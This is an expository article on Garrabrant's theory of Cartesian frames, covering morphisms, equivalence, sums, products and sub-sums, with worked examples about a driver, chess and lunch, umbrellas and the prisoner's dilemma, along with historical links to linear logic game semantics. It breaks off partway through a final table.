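# Operations on Cartesian frames: combining agents and taking them apart

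## Frames, morphisms and equivalence

A Cartesian frame is a matrix that describes a situation in which an agent has a choice. Each row is one of the agent's options, each column is one way everything outside the agent could be, and each entry is the world that results from that combination. The theory covers how to compare such matrices, how to combine the matrices of several agents into that of a larger agent, such as a team, and how to take a larger agent apart again.

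Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory behind AI safety, published the theory as a sequence of twelve online posts in October and November 2020. In the first, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he offered it as a successor to the usual picture, in which an agent and its environment exchange inputs and outputs over time. That picture treats the boundary between agent and environment as a basic fact and has no good way to represent an agent that is part of another agent. A Cartesian frame also has a boundary, but it is only one of many ways to divide the same set of worlds.

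A year later, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild presented a fragment of the theory to philosophers in *Cartesian Frames* (2021). They illustrate agents within agents with a corporation, where a personal assistant may be part of the sales department and of the company but not of the finance department. The assistant, the departments and the company each count as an agent at some level of description.

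The operations on frames apply to any matrices, but the resulting matrix may not describe the choice or team that someone had in mind. Checking whether it does requires worked examples.

### The matrix

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options, E is a set of environments, and · is a function that takes an option a and an environment e to a world a · e in W. The sets may be infinite, but small finite ones are enough to show how frames work.

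Garrabrant and colleagues use a driver who must choose between a seaside road and a highway. By the seaside she arrives on time and enjoys the view if the sun shines, arrives on time without a view if it is cloudy, and arrives late without a view if it rains. The highway is always fast and never scenic. The "worlds" in this example are simply numbers for how much she likes each outcome:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
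|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A row can be a conditional plan as well as a single action. If the driver could check the weather before setting out, the matrix would need further rows, including "seaside unless it rains", with the entries 5, 5, 7. The matrix above has no such row, so she has to choose without knowing the weather. A column fixes the world that would result from each of the agent's options, and it can cover much more than the weather, including what other people do.

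The main assumption in the definition is that every row can be combined with every column. Newcomb's problem illustrates this. A predictor puts money in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone, and the agent chooses between taking the opaque box and taking both that box and a second one. The frame has two rows (one box, two boxes) and two columns (money, no money), and all four combinations appear as entries, including the two that a good predictor makes very unlikely. A frame holds no probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues list a probability measure over environments as future work. It also contains no theory of rational choice. Replacing each world with a pair of utilities turns the matrix into the normal form of a two-player game, but the theory itself only describes what an agent could do.

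One way to measure what an agent could do is by which facts it can guarantee. An agent can ensure a set S of worlds if some row lies entirely in S, as Garrabrant (2020) defines it in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides of an October 2020 talk. The driver can ensure {5} by taking the highway, so she can also ensure any set that contains 5, such as {5, 7}. She cannot ensure {7}, because no row consists only of sevens. The same row has to work for every column, so an agent that can ensure S can bring S about without any information about the environment.

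### Morphisms and strength

Suppose the driver now discovers a country road, as fast as the highway in any weather and with a pleasant view:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Her situation has plainly improved, and the theory has a precise way to relate the two-road frame to the three-road frame. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

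a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g maps options in C to options in D, while h maps environments in the opposite direction, from D to C. The condition requires that, for every option a in C and environment f in D, pairing a with h(f) in C gives the same world as pairing g(a) with f in D.

For the driver, let C be the two-road frame and D the three-road frame, let g send each road to the road of the same name, and let h send each kind of weather to itself. There are six equations to check, one for each of the two old roads in each of the three kinds of weather. The seaside in rain gives 1 in both frames, the seaside in sun gives 7 in both, and the other four equations have a 5 on each side. So g and h form a morphism from C to D. There is no morphism from D to C, because it would have to send the country road to an old road whose entries include a 6, and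 C's matrix contains no 6.

In the second post of the sequence, *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes a morphism from C to D as an interface that lets the agent of C play the game of D while it seems to that agent that it is still playing its own. He also gives a shorter reading, which later cases mostly rely on. If there is a morphism from C to D, then the agent of D is at least as strong as the agent of C, because it can steal the strategies of C's agent.

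The definition supports this reading because every entry g(a) ⋆ f in the row g(a) equals a · h(f), which is an entry in the row a. So if the row a lies in S, the row g(a) does too, and D's agent can ensure whatever C's agent can.

The converse fails, so a morphism compares more than guarantees. For example, one frame has the rows (w₀, w₁) and (w₂, w₃), and another has the rows (w₀, w₁) and (w₃, w₂). Both agents can ensure exactly the sets that contain {w₀, w₁} or {w₂, w₃}. But a morphism also requires every world in the column h(f) to occur in the column f. The first frame has the columns {w₀, w₂} and {w₁, w₃}, and the second has {w₀, w₃} and {w₁, w₂}. No column of either frame fits inside a column of the other, so there is no morphism in either direction. Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists between large frames, and he conjectures that the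 problem may be NP-complete, which would place it in a class of problems with no known fast algorithm.

One agent can be "at least as strong" as another because it has more options or because it faces fewer environments. Garrabrant's example is a student deciding whether to study for a test. Yesterday she could also have copied another student's answers for a sure A+, so yesterday's matrix has an extra row. If she learns today that her teacher is demanding, her matrix loses the column in which the teacher is typical. There is a morphism from her present frame to each of these frames, but there is none between the two in either direction.

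Having fewer possible environments is not always good for the agent. If the driver learns that it will not be sunny, her matrix loses its last column and she counts as at least as strong as before, although she has lost her only chance of a 7. Treating this as strength is safest in a zero-sum game, where the environment is the agent's opponent and restricting it can only help the agent.

The two kinds of strength can rank a pair of frames in opposite orders. Garrabrant imagines an agent and an environment that produce w₁ if both offer a handshake and w₀ otherwise. This frame is a two-by-two matrix with w₁ in one corner and w₀ everywhere else. A second frame has only one entry, w₀. There is a morphism from the handshake frame to the one-entry frame, because the one-entry frame is what remains if the environment promises not to shake hands, which leaves the agent with less to worry about. A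 morphism also runs the other way, because the agent of the handshake frame has an extra option. Each agent is therefore at least as strong as the other, even though w₁ is possible only in the handshake frame.

The same happens in the two-road example as with handshakes. Both roads give 5 when it is cloudy, and the highway gives 5 in any weather, so morphisms run both ways between the two-road frame and a frame whose only entry is 5. The drivers in these two frames can ensure exactly the same sets, but only the two-road driver has any chance of a sunny drive along the sea. Having morphisms in both directions is therefore too loose a test for whether two frames describe the same situation.

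### Duals and duplicates

A stricter test has to treat rows and columns alike, as the definition of a frame already does. The dual of C, written C\*, swaps the options and environments of C, so its matrix is the transpose of C's. In the dual of the two-road frame, the rows are rain (1, 5), cloud (5, 5) and sun (7, 5), and the "agent" is whatever determines the weather. It can ensure {5} by choosing cloud. Taking the dual twice returns the original frame. A morphism (g, h) from C to D becomes a morphism (h, g) from D\* to C\*. The direction reverses, so a change that makes the agent stronger makes the environment weaker.

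The dual is mathematically simple, but its meaning is less clear because the columns of a frame may stand for an agent's uncertainty rather than anybody's choice. The dual then swaps the "could" in "I could do this" with the "could" in "the world could be like that". Garrabrant accepts that this may be odd. The symmetry is still useful because it gives every operation on agents a matching operation on environments.

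Suppose the driver's matrix lists "highway, radio on" and "highway, radio off" as separate options. Both rows are 5, 5, 5, so with respect to these worlds they are the same option, and it doesn't matter whether the matrix lists it once or twice. Garrabrant and colleagues define an equivalence between frames that ignores such repetition. Two options are duplicates if they give the same world in every environment, and two environments are duplicates if they give the same world for every option. Merging all duplicates yields the frame's biextensional collapse. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are the same matrix up to the names and order of the rows and columns.

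Biextensional equivalence can also be defined through morphisms. Two frames are equivalent exactly when there are morphisms in both directions such that a round trip from either frame to the other and back always takes an option to one with an identical row. The driver and the fixed 5 fail this requirement because the round trip takes the seaside road (1, 5, 7) to the highway (5, 5, 5).

Nearly every later claim that two frames are "the same" means that they are biextensionally equivalent. This puts more weight on worlds than on options, because it distinguishes options only by the worlds they lead to.

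### Coarser worlds

Whether two rows are duplicates depends on how finely W distinguishes between worlds. If W distinguished worlds by whether the radio was on, the two highway rows would differ. To change the level of description, we can replace each entry w of the matrix with p(w), where p is a function from W to another set V. The row and column labels stay the same. If every element of V is the image of some world in W, V is a coarser version of W, in which several worlds may count as one.

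The example in the paper is a snack. The worlds are an apple, an orange and chocolate. The agent either asks for chocolate or does not, and there are four environments, according to which fruit is on offer and whether there is chocolate as well:

| | orange only | apple only | orange and chocolate | apple and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| do not ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

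No two columns agree. But suppose only the agent's enjoyment of the snack matters, scored as 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The top row becomes 2, 2, 3, 3 and the bottom row 2, 2, 2, 2. The two columns without chocolate are now duplicates, and so are the two with it. The collapse therefore has two columns, with rows (2, 3) and (2, 2). It no longer distinguishes the kinds of fruit, because the difference is irrelevant to the decision.

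Equivalent frames stay equivalent under such a change, and frames that were not equivalent may become so. The driver's two frames, for example, become equivalent when we replace the outcome 1 by "late" and the outcomes 5, 6 and 7 by "on time". In the three-road frame, the highway and the country road become duplicate rows, and cloud and sun become duplicate columns. Removing the duplicates leaves a two-by-two matrix with "late" in one corner. The two-road frame reduces to the same matrix, so discovering the country road makes no difference to a driver who cares only about being on time.

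Going from coarse to fine is harder because many detailed worlds can correspond to one coarse world, and something has to determine which one occurs.

### Six special frames

A few very small or very lopsided frames turn up throughout the theory. In the table, S is any subset of W.

| Frame | Options | Environments | What the agent can ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | one | nothing |
| ⊤ | one | none | every set, even the empty one |
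| null | none | none | nothing |
| 1 | one | one for each world in W | only W itself |
| ⊥ | one for each world in W | one | every non-empty set |
| 1_S (promise frame) | one | one for each world in S | S and every set that contains it |

The odd-looking entries for 0, ⊤ and null follow from the definition of ensuring. The agents of 0 and null have no options, so they have no rows and can't ensure any set. The agent of ⊤ has a single row with no entries, which lies in every set, so it ensures every set. There is exactly one morphism from 0 to any frame and one from any frame to ⊤, which puts 0 at the bottom of the scale of strength and ⊤ at the top.

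The frame 1 belongs to a bystander, who has no influence and only learns which world has come about. Its dual ⊥ belongs to an agent that chooses the world. The promise frame 1_S is the bystander's frame with a promise that the world will lie in S. 1_S connects the two measures of power, because an agent can ensure S exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to its frame. Such a morphism picks out one row b of the agent's frame and sends each column f to the world b ⋆ f, which is possible only if all those worlds lie in S.

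### The operations in outline

A Cartesian frame is exactly a Chu space, an object named after Po-Hsiang Chu that category theorists had studied for decades before Garrabrant applied it to agents. Pratt (1999) had already interpreted the operations of linear logic over these matrices in the lecture notes *Chu Spaces*. Linear logic dates from the 1980s and treats assumptions as resources that a proof uses up. Garrabrant adopted its symbols and its division of the operations into "additive" and "multiplicative" ones. His own contribution is to interpret the mathematics in terms of agents, and the cases test that interpretation. The vocabulary can mislead, because the operation called "product" is one of the additive ones.

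His later post *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* distinguishes three of the operations using the example of an AI system that supervises two robots. In the sum, the supervisor chooses which robot to take over and then chooses that robot's action, while the other robot runs on its own. In the product, something in the supervisor's environment, such as its human operator, chooses which robot the supervisor controls. In the tensor, the supervisor controls both robots at once.

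Parts of agents can also be additive or multiplicative. In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, an additive subagent has fewer options than the whole agent, like a person who has made a commitment. A multiplicative subagent has less refined options, like a football player whose decision leaves open what the rest of the team will do.

| Operation | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Dual, C\* | Agent and environment change places. |
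| Sum, C ⊕ D | The agent chooses which of the two frames to act in. |
| Product, C & D | The environment chooses which of the two frames the agent acts in, and the agent has a plan for each. |
| Tensor, C ⊗ D | Two agents act as one team, against every environment compatible with both their frames. |
| Par, C ⅋ D | The dual of the tensor: it joins the two environments instead of the two agents. |
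| Internal hom, C ⊸ D | D with an open place for the agent of C. |
| Sub-sum | A sum without some of its columns, from which one can still recover both original frames. |
| Sub-tensor | A tensor without some of its columns, from which one can still recover both original frames. |
| Committing | Keep only some of the rows. |
| Assuming | Keep only some of the columns. |
| Externalizing | Move part of the agent's choice into the environment. |
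| Internalizing | Move part of the environment into the agent. |

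## Choosing a game or being assigned one: chess, lunch and umbrellas

The simplest way to combine two frames is to let an agent choose between them. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* introduces this with Rebecca, who has a chess board and a plate of food. Rebecca the chess player is choosing an opening, and lunch isn't among her options. Rebecca the eater is considering putting her plate down on the board and having lunch. A third Rebecca can choose between chess and lunch as well as between the moves within each, and her frame is the sum of the other two frames.

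### The sum

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same set of worlds W. Their sum C ⊕ D has the options A ⊔ B and the environments E × F. The disjoint union A ⊔ B keeps an option of C distinct from an option of D even if they have the same name. E × F is the set of all pairs (e, f) with e from E and f from F. Given a pair (e, f), an option a from A produces the world a · e, and an option b from B produces b ⋆ f.

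So the numbers of options add, but the numbers of environments multiply, because each environment (a column) has to fix the world that results from every option. An environment of the chess frame fixes what happens after each opening, but not what happens if Rebecca eats instead. An environment of the lunch frame fixes what happens when she eats, but not what happens if she plays chess. The third Rebecca could do either, so each of her environments has to be a pair, with one environment from each frame.

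Garrabrant's slides add up two abstract frames with two rows and two columns each, and these can stand for chess and lunch. Suppose Rebecca opens with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn against an opponent who attacks or defends:

| chess | attack | defend |
|---|---|---|
| king's pawn | w₀ | w₁ |
| queen's pawn | w₂ | w₃ |

At lunch she eats quickly or slowly, and the food is hot or cold:

| lunch | hot | cold |
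|---|---|---|
| eat quickly | w₄ | w₅ |
| eat slowly | w₆ | w₇ |

The sum has four rows and four columns:

| chess ⊕ lunch | attack, hot | attack, cold | defend, hot | defend, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king's pawn | w₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| queen's pawn | w₂ | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |
| eat quickly | w₄ | w₅ | w₄ | w₅ |
| eat slowly | w₆ | w₇ | w₆ | w₇ |

Each world in the two chess rows appears twice because the temperature of the food doesn't affect the chess game. If Rebecca gives up lunch, the two lower rows disappear, the duplicate columns merge, and the result is the original chess frame.

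Garrabrant also interprets the sum as a sequence of events. Rebecca first chooses a game. She then makes her move in that game, while the environment does something that may depend on which game she chose. The matrix doesn't record this order, only how the environment responds to each choice.

The sum includes every pair of environments, even pairs that don't make sense. For example, even if a thunderstorm would disturb Rebecca at either activity, the sum has a column in which the storm comes only if she plays chess. This environment is spurious, a problem that the prisoner's dilemma example will illustrate.

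### The product

Rebecca may also not get to choose. Suppose a friend is about to arrive, either to play chess or to have lunch with her, and she has to be ready for both. The product C & D describes this. Its options are the pairs (a, b) in A × B, with one option from each frame, and its environments are the disjoint union E ⊔ F. The pair (a, b) produces the world a · e if the environment is some e from E, and b ⋆ f if it is some f from F.

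A pair is therefore a plan, and the agent carries out only half of it. With the frames above, the plan "king's pawn if it is chess, eat slowly if it is lunch" is the row w₀, w₁, w₆, w₇ under the columns attack, defend, hot and cold. The environment first chooses the game, the agent sees which one it is, and then both act within that game.

### Rain and sun

A smaller pair of frames makes the contrast between the two operations easier to see. It is raining in one frame and sunny in the other, and in both the agent can carry an umbrella or not. There are four worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), nr (no umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun) and ns (no umbrella, sun). Each frame has two rows and one column. The entries are ur and nr in the rain frame, and us and ns in the sun frame.

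The slides work out only the product. The sum follows from its definition, and it has four rows and a single column, since there is only one way to pair one environment with one environment:

| rain ⊕ sun | (rain, sun) |
|---|---|
| choose rain, carry umbrella | ur |
| choose rain, no umbrella | nr |
| choose sun, carry umbrella | us |
| choose sun, no umbrella | ns |

This agent picks the weather. Over these four worlds the sum is the frame ⊥, whose agent simply chooses the world. The product has four rows and two columns:

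| rain & sun | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| always carry umbrella | ur | us |
| never carry umbrella | nr | ns |
| carry it only in rain | ur | ns |
| carry it only in sun | nr | us |

This agent can't affect the weather but knows what it is before deciding about the umbrella. Someone who must decide without knowing the weather has only the first two rows of the product. That two-by-two frame is neither the sum nor the product of the rain and sun frames.

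The sets of worlds that each agent can ensure reflect these differences. A plan (a, b) in a product stays inside a set S only if the row a and the row b both do. So an agent can ensure S in the product exactly when she can ensure it in both of the original frames. In a sum, she can ensure S exactly when she can ensure it in at least one of them, as long as both frames have an environment. The four worlds form 16 sets, and a count for each frame gives the following:

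| Frame | Rows × columns | Sets the agent can ensure | Whether it rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather unknown | 2 × 2 | 7 | neither observable nor controllable |
| product | 4 × 2 | 9 | observable |
| rain only, or sun only | 2 × 1 | 12 | already settled |
| sum | 4 × 1 | 15 | controllable |

The last column uses two more definitions from the slides. An agent controls a set S if she has one row entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. She can observe S if, for any two of her options, she also has an option that agrees with one of them when the resulting world is in S and with the other when it is not. In the product, "carry it only in rain" is such an option for "always" and "never", and so is "carry it only in sun" with the roles reversed.

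If a frame has at least one environment, its agent can't both observe and control the same set. When S is observable, each column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the agent's choice of row has no effect on whether S holds.

Products and observation are so closely linked that Garrabrant later used products to redefine what it means to observe a set. Under this second definition, an agent can observe a set S if her frame is equivalent to a product of two frames, one whose worlds all lie in S and one whose worlds all lie outside it. The environment assigns her to one of the two frames, and she can plan differently for each.

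A product can also include a situation in which the agent has no choice to make. A third version of the umbrella example in the slides adds an environment in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. The matrix gains a column whose four entries are all the same world m. The new frame is the product of the earlier frame and one that contains only m. The agent can still observe rain, but she controls nothing, because every set she can ensure contains m and every set she can prevent excludes m.

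The product is the right description for anyone who can look out of the window before leaving home. The sum would suit a traveller who can choose between a rainy town and a sunny one, but it is wrong for someone at home. Both matrices follow correctly from applying their definitions to the same two frames. The frames contain no information about who determines the weather, so the person who builds the model has to supply it.

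Garrabrant notes in *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* that replacing worlds with coarser ones preserves sums and products, but doesn't in general preserve the tensor. Suppose that only getting wet matters, so that nr becomes "wet" and the other three worlds become "dry". Coarsening the product above gives the same matrix as coarsening the two small frames and then taking their product. After we remove duplicates, this matrix has two rows, (dry, dry) and (wet, dry). The frame with unknown weather reduces to the same two rows. An agent who cares only about staying dry therefore gains nothing by knowing the weather, since she can always carry the umbrella.

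### The weakest and the strongest frame

The frames in the last table are in that order because the agent of a sum is at least as strong as the agent of either part. The sum is also the weakest frame for which this is true. Category theorists call an object with a precise version of these properties a coproduct. The proof that the sum is a coproduct consists of writing down the morphisms.

A morphism from C to C ⊕ D sends each option a to itself and each pair (e, f) to e. It meets the condition for a morphism because the entry of C ⊕ D for a and (e, f) is a · e by definition. Similarly, a morphism from D to C ⊕ D sends each option b to itself and each pair (e, f) to f. These morphisms show that the third Rebecca can do whatever the chess player or the eater can do.

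Now let K = (P, Q, ∘) be any other frame that is at least as strong as both C and D. Then there are morphisms (g₀, h₀) from C to K and (g₁, h₁) from D to K. Build a morphism (g, h) from C ⊕ D to K as follows:

- g sends each a in A to g₀(a) and each b in B to g₁(b).
- h sends each q in Q to the pair (h₀(q), h₁(q)).

Pairing an option a from A with h(q) in the sum gives a · h₀(q), which equals g₀(a) ∘ q because (g₀, h₀) is a morphism. The same calculation with g₁ and h₁ works for the options from B. So K is at least as strong as the sum, which makes the sum the weakest frame that is at least as strong as both parts.

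(g, h) is also the only morphism that agrees with the two given ones, because g must equal g₀ on A and g₁ on B, and the two halves of h(q) must be h₀(q) and h₁(q). The definition of a coproduct includes this uniqueness because comparing frames by strength alone is too loose.

Suppose the agent who picks the weather gains a fifth option, "carry an umbrella and leave the weather to chance". Her frame now has two columns, with four constant rows and a fifth row (ur, us). There are morphisms in both directions between this frame and the four-by-one sum, so their agents count as equally strong, but the frames are not equivalent. The larger frame fails the uniqueness requirement because two different morphisms lead from it to the sum, one for each column. They agree on the four original options and differ only in whether they send the fifth to ur or to us.

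The corresponding fact about products needs no new calculation, because a product is a sum seen from the side of the environment:

C & D = (C\* ⊕ D\*)\*

The dual C\* has options E and environments A, and D\* has options F and environments B. Their sum has options E ⊔ F and environments A × B. Taking the dual of this sum swaps the two sets, giving options A × B and environments E ⊔ F, as in the definition of the product.

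Duals also reverse morphisms. There is a morphism from C\* to C\* ⊕ D\*, so there is one from C & D to C, and likewise one to D. The agent of the product is therefore no stronger than the agent of either part. If a frame K has morphisms to both C and D, then C\* and D\* both have morphisms to K\*. By the result just proved for sums, there is exactly one matching morphism from C\* ⊕ D\* to K\*, and its reverse goes from K to C & D. The product is thus the strongest frame that is no stronger than either part.

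This holds in the umbrella case even though the product has four rows and the rain frame only two. The extra rows come from planning for sun, which the agent of the rain frame doesn't need to do. She knows it is raining and can ensure {ur}, whereas the agent of the product can't, because it might be sunny. The agent who doesn't know the weather illustrates the other half of the statement. Her frame has morphisms to the rain frame and the sun frame, so it must have one to the product. That morphism sends "umbrella" to "always carry umbrella" and "no umbrella" to "never carry umbrella".

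### Frames that change nothing, and one that changes too much

Both operations are commutative and associative, up to the names of rows and columns, so Rebecca can choose among any number of games, grouped in any way. Each operation also has an identity, a frame that leaves any frame combined with it unchanged.

The identity for the sum is 0, the frame with no options and one environment. It adds no rows and pairs each column of C with the same single environment, so C ⊕ 0 is C. The identity for the product is ⊤, which has one option and no environments. Each plan in C & ⊤ combines an option from C with ⊤'s only option, which the agent never uses because ⊤ adds no columns.

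Swapping the two identities produces a frame with no rows or no columns. In C & 0 the agent might be assigned a game in which she has no options, so she can't form a complete plan and the frame has no rows. C ⊕ ⊤ has no columns, because each column is a pair whose second half would have to come from an empty set. These results fit the reading in terms of strength, since 0 is at the bottom of the scale and ⊤ at the top.

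Reading the sum as a choice works much less well for null, the frame with no options and no environments. Offering Rebecca null alongside chess gives her no new options, but the sum of the two has no environments and is therefore equivalent to ⊤, whose agent can ensure everything. The universal property requires this, because there must be a morphism from null to the sum. A morphism from null to a frame K includes a function from K's environments to the empty set, which exists only if K has no environments. "The agent chooses which frame to act in" is a safe description of the sum only when both frames have at least one environment.

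### One robot or two

The AI supervisor example in *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* shows how the two kinds of choice differ from the tensor, in which agents work as a team. The supervisor has a mining robot and a drilling robot. To see where the three matrices differ, suppose it can make the mining robot do three things and the drilling robot four.

The sum has 3 + 4 = 7 rows, one for each action of each robot. Each column pairs an environment for the mining robot, which applies if the supervisor takes over that robot, with an environment for the drilling robot, which applies if the supervisor takes over that one instead. Each robot's environment includes the other robot, which continues to run on its own.

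The product and the tensor both have 3 × 4 = 12 rows, with the same labels. In the product, "dig left, drill deep" means the supervisor will dig left if its human operator hands it the mining robot and drill deep if the operator hands it the drilling robot. Only one of these will happen. In the tensor, the same label means both happen at once, so the columns have to describe the surroundings of the pair of robots. The list of options alone isn't enough to tell whether somebody controls two things or only has a plan for each.

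The tensor, which represents teamwork, also distributes over the sum, which represents choice. For example, a supervisor that runs the mining robot with whichever of two drilling robots it prefers has the same frame as a supervisor that chooses between two ready-made teams, each pairing the mining robot with one of the drilling robots.

### Earlier games for the same symbols

Logicians had explained these symbols through games long before anyone applied them to agents. Andreas Blass published such an account, *A game semantics for linear logic*, in 1992. His later and easier *Is game semantics necessary?* starts from an ambiguity in the word "and". Suppose a computer program has access to data of type A "and" of type B, and may use that access once. It might receive both pieces of data, or only the one it asks for. Linear logic tracks how often a program uses its data, so it needs separate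 symbols for the two cases, A ⊗ B for both pieces and A & B for the program's choice of one.

Blass describes the second case as an exchange between a client, who wants data, and a server, which supplies them. For A & B, the client chooses A or B and the server has to deliver it. For A ⊕ B, the server chooses and announces its choice. Longer formulas take more steps. With [(A & B) ⊕ (C & D)] & [(E & F) ⊕ (G & H)], the client first picks one of the square brackets, the server picks a half of that bracket, and the client picks one of the two letters in that half. Negation swaps the roles of client and server.

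This matches the sum and the product of frames if the agent is the server and the environment is the client. A cook who has to be ready for either of two orders is like the agent in the product, and a cook who decides on the dish of the day is like the agent in the sum. The symbols can confuse a reader who knows them from linear logic, because & gives the client a free choice, while Garrabrant's agent is the server.

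Blass's account and Garrabrant's share the additive operations and the rule by which ⊗ distributes over ⊕. Negation also exchanges dual operations in Blass's account, just as swapping agent and environment does for frames. In *Resource modalities in tensor logic*, Melliès and Tabareau regard games as more basic than linear logic and propose a variant of it without this symmetry, in which negating something twice doesn't return the original. But transposing a frame's matrix twice always returns the original, and the derivation of the product from the sum depends on this.

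The matrices are also older than Garrabrant's theory. Lafont and Streicher (1991), in *Games semantics for linear logic*, define a game as a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and an "evaluation bracket" that combines one of each. This is the same kind of triple as a Cartesian frame or one of Pratt's Chu spaces. They wanted the definition to cover finite-dimensional vector spaces and topological spaces too, and found that these games were enough to interpret all the connectives of propositional linear logic.

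In *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic*, which dates back to a 1992 technical report, Abramsky and Jagadeesan (2013) credit Lafont and Streicher's model with only "rudimentary game-theoretic content". In their own games, a Player and an Opponent take turns, and a strategy specifies the Player's answer at each position. The choice in A & B is then a move in the game. The Opponent plays "left" or "right", and the game continues in that component. They find that strategies that depend only on the Opponent's last move are enough for ⊗ and its dual, but not for & and ⊕.

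Their objection also applies to Cartesian frames, because a row is a complete strategy and the matrix contains no moves or turns. In one of their examples, a person plays white against one chess champion and black against another, and copies each champion's moves onto the other board, so that if she loses one game she wins the other. A theory can describe how she does this only if it represents who moves when. A frame could list "copy the other board" as an option, but it wouldn't show how the option works.

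The coarser picture has the advantage that morphisms between frames compose without trouble, because they are pairs of ordinary functions. Abramsky and Jagadeesan show that strategies in Blass's original games don't always compose consistently: the result of composing three strategies can depend on which two are composed first. They trace the fault to his treatment of ⊗ when the Player has to open in both games at once. Without consistent composition there is no category, so the statement that the sum is a coproduct has no meaning.

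Garrabrant's reading is about agents, a subject the earlier readings didn't need. In Abramsky and Jagadeesan's games, a morphism from A to B is a winning strategy that represents a proof. For Garrabrant, a morphism compares the strength of two agents, and the two frames may belong to the same person, as Rebecca's do. The frames' entries are worlds that both frames share, rather than payoffs or pieces of data. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether linear logic can contribute anything further to the theory.

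The change of subject also means the operations can go wrong in a new way. A logician can accept every column of a sum because the definition calls for it, but someone using the sum to describe Rebecca has to check that each column is a way her surroundings could be. A column in which a storm comes only if she plays chess fails this check.

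## The prisoner's dilemma before and after a commitment

Because we know how storms work, we can reject the storm that comes only if Rebecca plays chess. The same problem occurs in a game with two moves on each side, which is small enough for us to check every column.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice. Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, writes Alice's side of the game as a frame whose worlds are her own payoffs:

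| Alice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| defect | 3 | 1 |

Alice gains 1 by defecting whatever Bob does, but she prefers mutual cooperation (2) to mutual defection (1). The four payoffs all differ, so each one identifies both moves. Each column describes only what Bob might do, and his payoffs and motives don't appear.

### Adding two commitments

If Alice commits to cooperating before the game starts, her frame has the single row (2, 0). If she commits to defecting, it has the single row (3, 1). Both are promise frames. Once she is bound to cooperate, Alice has no power left and knows only that her payoff will be 0 or 2.

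The uncommitted Alice can make either move and has no others. Since the agent of a sum chooses which of two frames to act in, one would expect her frame to be the sum of the two committed ones. But each committed frame has two columns, so the sum has four:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

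Each column specifies what Bob does if Alice cooperates and what he does if she defects. In the first two columns, he does the same thing in both cases. In the third he copies her move, and in the fourth he does the opposite. He would have to see her move to do either, and in the prisoner's dilemma he can't. The last two columns are therefore spurious environments, which the sum includes although the situation rules them out.

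The extra columns appear because a commitment discards the pairing between payoffs in the same column. In Alice's original frame, the column "Bob cooperates" pairs the 2 she gets by cooperating with the 3 she would have got by defecting. The frame (2, 0) keeps the 2 but not its pairing with the 3. When we add (3, 1) back, the sum therefore includes one column that pairs the 2 with the 3 and another that pairs it with the 1.

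Whether this is a mistake depends on the situation we want to describe. As Garrabrant points out, the four-column matrix would be correct for a modified dilemma in which Bob can see Alice's choice, because Bob would then have four strategies, one for each column. The sum also fits if Alice announces a binding commitment before Bob moves, since he can respond to the announcement. The two-column matrix fits if Alice keeps her decision secret. The committed frames are the same whether or not she announces her decision, so no operation that uses only those frames could distinguish the two cases.

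Checking what Alice can ensure wouldn't reveal the extra columns either, because in both matrices the top row contains exactly the payoffs 0 and 2 and the bottom row exactly 1 and 3. The frames do differ in their morphisms. There is a morphism from the four-column frame to the two-column frame, which sends each of Alice's moves to itself and each of Bob's two moves to the column of the same name. There is none in the other direction, because it would have to match the column in which Bob copies Alice, with payoffs 2 and 1, to an original column with no other payoffs, and the original columns contain 2 and 3, or 0 and 1. The Alice of the real game is therefore strictly stronger than the agent of the sum, since she faces only two possible columns for Bob instead of four.

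### Sub-sums

Garrabrant's remedy is to delete columns from the sum, but not so many that the original frames disappear. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A sub-sum of C and D has all the options of the sum, A ⊔ B, and a subset X of its environments E × F, with the same entries as before. It must also meet two conditions:

- The rows from A, with the columns in X, form a frame equivalent to C.
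- The rows from B, with the columns in X, form a frame equivalent to D.

C ⊞ D is the set of all such frames. It may contain many frames or none, whereas C ⊕ D is a single frame.

The two committed Alices give 2⁴ = 16 subsets of columns to consider. Each committed frame has only one row, and equivalence ignores duplicate columns, so a committed frame is equivalent to (2, 0) exactly when its entries include both 2 and 0 and nothing else. Likewise, the bottom row must contain both 3 and 1. A subset of columns therefore qualifies exactly when all four payoffs remain.

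Each payoff occurs in two of the four columns, so we can delete any one column without losing a payoff. That gives one qualifying subset with four columns and four with three columns. Two columns have only four entries between them, so they must not share a payoff, and only two of the six possible pairs meet this condition. A single column has too few entries, and so does the empty subset. The total is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7:

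| Columns kept | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 1, 3 |
| all except "does the opposite" | 2, 0, 2 | 3, 1, 1 |
| all except "copies Alice" | 2, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 3 |
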